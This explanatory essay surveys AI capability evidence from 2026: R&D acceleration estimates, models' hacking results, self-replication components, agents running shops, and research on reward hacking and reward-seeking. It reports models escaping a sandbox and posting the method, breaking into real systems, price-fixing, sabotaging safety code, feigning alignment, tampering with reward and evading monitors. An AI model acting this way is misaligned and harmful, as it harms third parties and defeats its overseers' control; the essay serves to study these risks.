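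Companies have directly trained models to do one part of AI development, writing and debugging research code. Models' ability to monitor runs and answer technical questions may have transferred from other training, but OpenAI could have trained these skills in private environments. Models have not been shown to choose research directions as well as a good researcher does.

### How far real work lags behind benchmarks

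The writer Ramez Naam argues that figures from inside the companies contradict the charts behind many forecasts of very fast progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. The figure is about nine minutes for Google DeepMind, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model in October 2026. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

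Naam compares these figures with estimates based on benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Applying that rule to newer models gives horizons of about 8.8 hours, 33 times OpenAI's internal figure of 16 minutes, and about 6.2 hours, 41 times DeepMind's figure of 9 minutes.

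The success rates at two task lengths make a rough check possible. Suppose that the typical task in each group is near the geometric middle of its range, so 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, and that success falls with length along the curve METR uses. The two rates for each month then fix the whole curve:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
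| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result at 80% agrees with Naam's figure more closely than the method justifies, because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes and leaves out adjustments that Naam's figure includes. Still, the agreement suggests that 16 minutes is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's data.

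The table also supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than benchmark trends predict, since it rose by only about 30% in seven months. Over the same period the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, so agents improved a lot at hard tasks but became only slightly more reliable at easy ones. The 50% horizon doubled every five months, which is somewhat slower than the 3.6 months for METR's tasks.

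One likely reason is that agents fail short real tasks because of problems unrelated to difficulty, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, which makes the comparison fairer because METR removes tasks with confusing instructions. The adjustment is inexact because someone has to decide which requests were impossible and which the agent failed to understand. For a manager deciding how much work to delegate, the unadjusted figure is the relevant one, because unclear requests are part of the job.

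A larger problem is that the two sides may measure human time differently. The people METR times are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist could be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. METR found a 5-to-18-fold difference on its own code, which would reduce the gap for OpenAI to between about 2 and 7. This correction is right only if OpenAI's classifier estimated the time for someone who already knew the project. If it estimated the time for a typical programmer, much more of the gap remains.

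The benchmark estimate in the comparison is also uncertain, because it is projected from an index. A projection five index points too high would double the estimated horizon.

Naam is therefore right that METR's chart doesn't show how long a job an AI company can safely hand to an agent. But the factor of 33 overstates the difference in ability, because it compares different kinds of people as well as different kinds of work. It also depends on choosing 80% success. At 50%, a working week on METR's tasks compares with about 2.2 hours at OpenAI, an 18-fold gap before correcting for familiarity with the project. For much of AI research, 50% is often good enough if people can recognise failures quickly, because a researcher can start ten cheap experiments and discard the ones that fail.

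### METR's study of Anthropic

Success rates on single tasks don't measure how much faster a whole company improves its models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They tracked the company's models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also considered other evidence and judged the overall speed-up to be a factor of about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

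METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would supply about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without that help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

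The models worked mostly as assistants. Claude was not yet doing major research on its own, though staff saw early signs of this in several parts of the training process. Anthropic's figures show that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, under supervision, compared with almost none earlier in the year. Both findings can be true if that quarter is mainly routine work rather than the steps that a new model's quality depends on.

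Several people have read the same benchmark scores differently. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for the jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) similarly fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

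The data from released models alone can be described as a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that results from unreleased models rule this out. METR saw three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

The causes of the acceleration are disputed, as is its size. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. This doesn't directly contradict METR, whose confident statement was about computing power for training, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments. Anthropic's gains look smaller compared with those of its rivals than with its own past, so it may partly have been catching up. iXBT reports that OpenAI's own version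 of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, far from double, even though its researchers also use agents all day.

The acceleration may also be narrower than an index suggests. Epoch AI found clear evidence on three measures that AI progress in general had sped up. Those measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, which are easy to check and which companies have targeted for improvement. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models for comparison. METR's index also uses tasks that are easy to grade, so its finding has the same limit. Anthropic could be improving twice as fast at such tasks and hardly any faster at judgement.

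Readers can't settle much of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and list what was missing, and it said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were just the main evidence it could publish. That is a fair reply, but it means the case for the 80% figure depends on trusting METR's judgement.

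Anthropic said publication could help competitors speed up their own research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR did publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic had told the public in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR put the figure from Anthropic's private data at 1.97.

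Public contests avoid the problem of secrecy. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, and anyone can inspect each improvement. In April METR separated people's contributions from agents' to see what can be learned from such contests about AI-driven research. But a trick that saves seconds on a small model may do nothing for a large one. The speedrun also has a quick check, so it can't test the ability to choose a problem.

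### Large speed-ups without full autonomy

Naam treats short time horizons as evidence against imminent runaway progress, but METR's study points to a way AI could greatly speed up research even if agents still need people at every stage. Suppose that coding and running experiments take half of a researcher's time, and that agents make this half 12 times faster without making any important decisions. A job that took 100 hours now takes 50 hours of thinking and about 4 hours of coding and experiments, so research goes about 1.85 times as fast.

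METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report had objected that the case for low risk overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it (METR, 2026). The review also found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people estimate such things badly. The same caution applies to METR's November study, in which staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If everyone were 12 times as productive and labour were the only constraint, progress would have risen far more than twofold. Either people overestimate the help, or computing power and other limits keep most of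 it from speeding up progress.

OpenAI's staff gave similar answers. In a poll of 101 people, the median answers for what they would give up for three months to keep their agents were 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These answers show that staff find the agents valuable, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

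Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, tried to infer the speed-up from output instead. Anthropic had reported producing eight times as much code. In a July analysis on METR's site, METR (2026), Kwa assumed that coding had once taken half of researchers' time and used a standard economic formula:

uplift = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other standard formulas also give more than 2.

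Kwa concludes from the eightfold growth in Anthropic's code that code can partly replace other research work. A team might, for example, test ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to test. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could use at most twice as much code even if coding took no time, because they would have only twice as much time for the other work.

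The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, but agents may write longer programs or build things nobody uses. One reader objected that, in their experience, easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones more often. If so, much of the extra code adds little. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree. Eight times as much code is good evidence that coding has become easier, but much weaker evidence about research.

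METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses an experiment instead of self-reports or counts of code. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because the models were assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to come from better researchers choosing the better model. However, the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast people work without AI. It also uses only one task, and the result can be checked by timing the script.

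The better-controlled evidence therefore supports large gains on the parts of research that have a quick check. How much more those gains can speed up research overall depends on the rest of the work. In the earlier example, with half the work 12 times faster, making that half 24 times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.85 to 1.92. If agents instead became 12 times faster at 80% of the work, research would go 3.75 times as fast. In its September report, OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It adds that computing power may also become a tighter limit, since an agent that proposes ten times as many experiments still needs the chips to run them.

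Progress on judgement tasks is therefore a better indicator of future acceleration than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks. If models stay at METR's borderline rating for several years, human decisions will keep limiting the speed of the loop even while agents write nearly all the code. If the past year's improvement continues, agents will start to take over those decisions.

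## Hacking, self-replication and acquiring money

Poor judgement about research directions may slow the development of better models, but judgement matters less in hacking, because an attacker quickly learns whether an attempt has worked and can try something else. The other skills in this section vary in how much judgement they need. Renting a server is a short technical task, while running a profitable business takes months of sensible decisions. Together, these skills would let an AI system leave its developer's computers and pay its own running costs. Hacking is also dangerous by itself, because criminals can direct an AI system to do it.

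### Why practice in coding teaches hacking

Most break-ins use a vulnerability, a fault in software or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. Looking for one is much like debugging. An agent that repairs a date function has to read unfamiliar code, work out which inputs make it fail, run it and learn from the errors. An agent looking for a vulnerability does the same, and also has to work out whether somebody could cause the fault on purpose. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the fault, is also programming. Moving through a network afterwards requires much of what a system administrator knows.

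Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, largely because of its hacking ability. According to Claw Times, a news site, Anthropic wrote that it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". The company said these abilities came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

The word "explicitly" does not rule out incidental training on security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, goes further and says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. But ordinary repositories contain security bugs, so a model can practise fixing them even if nobody set out to teach it hacking.

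Transfer from programming to hacking is still plausible. In controlled studies, small models gained little in other fields from practice in code repositories, but those fields had much less in common with programming than hacking has. Hacking and software skills have also improved at similar rates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the 80% horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. If both skills had the same source, they would probably improve at similar rates, though direct training in both could have the same effect.

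Some companies, including OpenAI, also train hacking directly. The July incident there involved agents in cybersecurity training as well as evaluation. At Anthropic, if its account is right, the skill transferred from other training, so a company that declined to buy hacking environments could still end up with a model that hacks well.

### How large the jump was

Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit for faults in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, according to Claw Times. That figure counts successful attempts, not separate discoveries. Anthropic's system card, the safety report released with Mythos Preview, describes a formal version of the test with 250 attempts. Each attempt started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Almost every success relied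 on the same two faults, which Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across the tests it exploited four different faults, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably.

Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 was smaller on 1,507 tasks that only required reproducing a known fault from a description. It succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried about the ability to combine faults into a complete attack. Combining faults is a form of long-horizon planning, which companies have trained directly for software work.

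Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its release caused no catastrophe, an argument that Epoch AI examined in June. The matching results show that Mythos Preview was not unique, but they don't make either model less capable. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about the longer term, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool.

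### Tests on simulated networks

AISI's short tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built two simulated networks in which an agent must carry out an attack from start to finish. One represents a company's office network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other includes systems that control industrial equipment. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, with those from its May report.

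| Model | Office network completed | Industrial network completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos Preview improved from one version to the next within about a month, without a new model release. A safety test on one version can therefore go out of date before the developer announces anything.

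In April the model completed 22 of the 32 office steps on average. Three of the ten attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Opus 4.6, the next best model at that point, averaged 16 and never finished. On the industrial network, the April version got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

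These networks are easier targets than well-run real ones. They are small, nobody is defending them, and the agent starts with access. Setting off an alarm also has no consequences, so a noisy attack can succeed after several failed attempts. In a real company, the first failure might end the attack. In another external test, according to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured and up-to-date sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain it.

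But AISI's figures probably understate what the models could do with more computing power. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the networks, and performance was still rising at that limit. Its time-horizon tests allowed only 2.5 million tokens, yet Mythos Preview always solved the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI needs harder tests to find the limits of the model's abilities, and it is building networks with active defences.

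### Attacks on real systems

Real attacks have so far been less sophisticated than the laboratory results might suggest. In a November post, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software, originally designed for companies to test their own security, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel".

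The agents mostly targeted basic mistakes such as default passwords and badly configured services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Good security practice protects against these, but a company that had escaped attack because nobody looked for its mistakes can no longer count on being overlooked. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale.

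The lack of novel attacks doesn't show that models are incapable of them. A criminal who can get in with a default password has no reason to try anything more sophisticated. Criminals also often use weaker models than AISI's best performers. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks, which put it seven months behind. It was four months behind on the short tasks. If the lag on networks stays at seven months, open models will match Mythos Preview's April results around the end of 2026, and their users can remove any safeguards. The NCSC has not treated the November pattern as a limit. Its next post, in December, was *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

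Some frontier models have also broken into real systems by accident. Anthropic identified four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

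The targets were real, which removes one of the main doubts about simulated networks. However, Anthropic had instructed the models to carry out an attack and had switched off the usual safeguards. It says its current live monitoring would have caught the behaviour. The incidents are strong evidence of capability, but they don't show that the models would attack without being asked.

### The parts of self-replication

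An AI system replicates itself if it starts a working copy on another computer without a person's help. If it can do this repeatedly, switching off the original is no longer enough to stop it. AISI's benchmark RepliBench (2025) divides the process into four parts:

- **Obtaining weights.** For a commercial model, this means getting them out of the developer's protected servers.
- **Obtaining computing power.** It needs a machine large enough to run the model, and usually money and an account to rent one. Some tasks involve passing the identity checks that financial services require.
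- **Copying.** It has to install the model on the new machine and get it running.
- **Persisting.** The copy has to keep its access to the machine when people try to remove it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and persisting. The tasks were simplified versions of the real actions, and AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

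Those results are more than a year old and predate Mythos Preview, which would probably do better on the parts that need hacking. Its system card gives some evidence of this. Testers put an early version in a secured sandbox and told it to escape and send a message to a researcher. It gained broad internet access, sent the message and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. To run anywhere else, the model would have needed its weights, but these were on computers separate from the sandbox, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model could reach them.

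For a commercial model, the weights may be the best-protected thing an agent needs to replicate itself, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An agent built on an open-weight model needs only to find a computer, install itself and stay there. The first self-replicating system may therefore not use the most capable model, and a developer that guards its own weights well reduces the risk only from its own models.

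### Why passing the parts is not enough

If a model has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each of the four parts and gets one try at each, it completes the whole process about 41% of the time (0.8^4).

The four parts may not fail independently, so scores of 80% on each are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 20% to 80% for the whole process. The rate is 80% if the failures always fall on the same attempts, perhaps because there is one kind of security that the model can't get past in any of the parts. If the failures never overlap, 80% of attempts fail at one part or another, which leaves a success rate of 20%.

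An average score is even less informative, because it can hide a weak part. If the parts are independent, a model that scores 65% on all four completes the process about 18% of the time. A model that scores 90% on two parts and 40% on the other two has the same average but completes the process only 13% of the time. The 2025 models were uneven in this way, with weaknesses in copying and persisting.

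To spread, a model also has to copy itself faster than defenders remove the copies. At a 41% success rate, a copy that gets two tries before someone shuts it down leaves 0.82 successors on average, so the number of copies shrinks. With three tries it leaves 1.23, so the number grows. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly cloud providers and other defenders notice, which RepliBench does not measure. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

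A better test of replication could follow the design of the simulated networks, where an agent passes only by completing the whole attack. It would give an agent an isolated imitation of the internet, with a bank, a cloud provider and staff who look for intruders, and count how many copies of the agent were still running a week later. Models have completed several parts of self-replication in simplified form, but none has been shown to complete the whole process, which would require passing a test like this. The improvements in some parts look like transfer from general computer work, though private training could also explain them.

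### A simulated shop and a real one

Running copies of a model costs money. If a server able to run a large model rented for $20 an hour, one copy would cost $14,400 for a 30-day month, and a system would have to earn or steal that much to keep the copy running.

Profit is an attractive score for a training environment because a program can read it from an account balance. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine, where it has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each job is easy, but the benchmark tests whether the agent can keep doing them sensibly for a long time, and performance often deteriorated. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. An agent might misread a delivery date, conclude that its stock had failed to arrive, and spend the rest of the run on a problem that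 did not exist.

Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, tried the same idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, called Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025 and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it did not accept.

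The simulated and real shops had some failures in common, such as losing track of facts. But a formula determined sales in the simulation, whereas real customers could plead for discounts, and many enjoyed seeing what they could get away with. A model trained only on the simulated machine would have had no practice refusing them.

By December 2025, newer Claude models with better tools were making a profit most weeks. The remaining failures were mainly errors of judgement. One agent was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a future onion delivery until an employee pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures. This is progress, but the shop had friendly customers, premises provided by Anthropic and people to do the physical work, so its profits don't show that an agent could make money among strangers who wanted to cheat it.

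Simulated businesses have since become harder. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending agents, describes a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and a competitive version in which several agents each run one machine. Other researchers have built a simulated supermarket and groups of online stores. *AutoVend* points out that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent did well or badly.

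A profit score also doesn't show whether the agent behaved acceptably. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a business evaluation and justified it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. In a test scored on profit alone, this would count as a success. The problem differs from that of the early shopkeepers, which failed because they were too easy to exploit.

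An AI system could also try to get money without running a business. During its break-in, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to pay for one with login details for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It then found a free email service, so failing to get money did not stop the attack. A large server is harder to get for free, so a lack of money may be a bigger barrier to replication than it was to this attack.

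That barrier also depends on what people allow agents to do, since an agent authorized to spend a company's money doesn't have to earn money to rent a server. In its trends report, AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading data.

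Models can now make money in simulated businesses and, with human help, in a small shop. It is unclear from outside whether this skill was trained directly or transferred from other training. No model has been shown to earn enough in an open market to pay for a large model's computing without a person providing the accounts or premises.

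## Reward hacking and reward-seeking learned in training

Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during an evaluation. Evaluations don't update the model, so the profit it made did not change it. If it had done the same in a training environment that rewarded profit, RL would have made price-fixing more likely. Training therefore affects what agents tend to do as well as what they can do.

Reward hacking can be a single trick that a model repeats because it once worked. Reward-seeking is the general tendency to do whatever seems likely to score well with the grader. It can go unnoticed for a long time, because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

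### How a flawed grader teaches a shortcut

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Suppose a function that returns the number of days in February checks only for divisibility by 4. It returns 29 for 1900 and fails a test that checks for 28. An agent can pass the test by adding the rule about centuries or by adding a line that returns 28 for 1900, but the second fix still gives the wrong answer for 2100.

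In a group of eight attempts, one might add the proper rule, three might add the special line and four might fail. The mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt gets −1. Training reinforces the shortcut in three attempts and the real repair in only one. If all eight attempts pass later, every advantage is zero, and training on this task can no longer make the model prefer the real repair.

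A second test that checks 2100 would reverse what the model learns. Only the real repair would pass, with an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven attempts would get −0.38 each. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, and one founder said that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

Impossible tasks are especially harmful if the grader has an exploitable flaw. Honest attempts all score zero, so one cheating attempt out of eight gets the full +2.65. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on recent experiments, notes that many of the tasks in this kind of RL seem to have been malformed or impossible, and so mainly taught models to cheat.

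Telling the model not to cheat may not help either. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave small models math puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that with ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. The score depended on the answer and not on whether the models obeyed, so training did nothing to preserve obedience.

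*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes OpenAI models that planned reward hacks in their written reasoning during training. One model wrote "Let's hack" after noticing that its program could report success immediately whenever the input was empty.

### Hide-and-seek

RL agents found loopholes of this kind well before companies used RL on language models. In 2019 OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see them, the seekers scored when they could see a hider, and neither team scored for what it did with the objects.

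Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The seekers then learned to move a box while standing on it, so they rode boxes up to the shelters and jumped in. In some versions of the game, hiders pushed the ramps out through the arena walls.

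The designers had planned neither the shelters nor the box-riding. People admire the first as tool use and regard the second as a fault in the simulator, but the game rewarded both in the same way. These agents knew nothing outside the game, including that a grader existed, so their behaviour was reward hacking without reward-seeking. A language model has been trained on text about graders, tests and AI training, so it can learn a more general lesson from a successful cheat.

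### When cheating on code spreads

Anthropic looked for that more general lesson in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers took a model that had so far learned only from text and taught it some ways of cheating on programming tests, through extra documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training runs. One cheat made the test program exit early with the signal for success.

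The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, its results worsened on evaluations unrelated to passing programming tests. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding harmful aims. When given code for AI safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users. Ordinary safety training on chat-like requests made the model behave well in chat, but the problems persisted in agentic tasks.

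Changing the instructions worked much better. In a technique called inoculation prompting, the researchers added a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because, in human writing, people who cheat against instructions tend to be dishonest in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat also picks up some of their other traits. Cheating no longer implies a bad character when the prompt permits it.

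The environments were real, but other parts of the set-up were artificial. Anthropic picked environments that it knew a model could cheat in, told the model how to cheat, and let the cheating continue until it was almost universal. A company that watched its training would normally stop long before that. The experiment therefore shows what can follow from unchecked reward hacking, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at AISI, outside Anthropic's systems, and published their code. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report some of the same spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment.

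In a larger experiment that Anthropic ran in August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a model in the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be hackable. They think a normal run might plausibly produce a similar model if Anthropic had made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

In simulated security tests modelled on recent incidents, the model left its sandbox, stole login details and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Under the three verdicts, cheating counts as trained directly in the 80 environments and as transferring to new ones, where it took more serious forms.

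But the model appeared aligned when it had neither a clear grader nor a rewarded way to misbehave, a limit on the spread that the 2025 experiment did not lead people to expect. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, according to Astral Codex Ten, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

The essay suggests that a model may see cheating on a graded exercise as part of its training, and so have no reason to regard itself as a villain. It compares this with an earlier experiment in which models trained to write insecure code began giving harmful advice on many subjects, but not if the user said the code was for a cybersecurity class. Inoculation prompting seems to rely on the same effect. But Anthropic's two experiments used different models and sets of environments, so comparing them can't establish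 why their results differed.

It is also unclear how reassuring this limit is. An agent at work often has something that looks like a grader, such as a test suite, a sales target or a manager's checklist. Qi and colleagues also say that their model's misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests of alignment, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming a problem is absent because those tests didn't find it.

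### Testing whether a model follows its grader

The 2026 model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, but written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives a model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an experiment to test whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. The study is by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

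The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the models have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers use training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

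The documents need to describe two parties with opposing preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that writes code in the style its grader likes may be trying to please the user, if it assumes the user likes that style too.

For a behaviour f, the measure is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

The first term is how often the model does f when it believes the grader G wants f and the other party D wants the opposite. The second is how often it does f when it believes D wants f and G wants the opposite. A positive gap means the model favors what it believes the grader wants.

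Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions saved at different stages of one RL run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor something and can complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of the o3 run | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
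|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. Before it read any documents, the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded task completion changed this little, while learning that it rewarded honesty made the model honest. This suggests that the model already assumed graders reward completion, which would be a reasonable conclusion from its training.

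The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. On average, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users or leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes the result more convincing, because all the gaps should have grown if later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

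To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward hack. These shifted towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This connects reward hacking to reward-seeking, since training on specific cheats made the model more responsive to graders in general.

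Because the preferences were invented, no real grader had ever rewarded the model for following them, so the reward-seeking in the late o3 versions counts as transferred from training. The finding is limited to coding-related tasks, the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the saved versions lacked a released model's safety training. The documents may also have favoured one party in a way nobody noticed.

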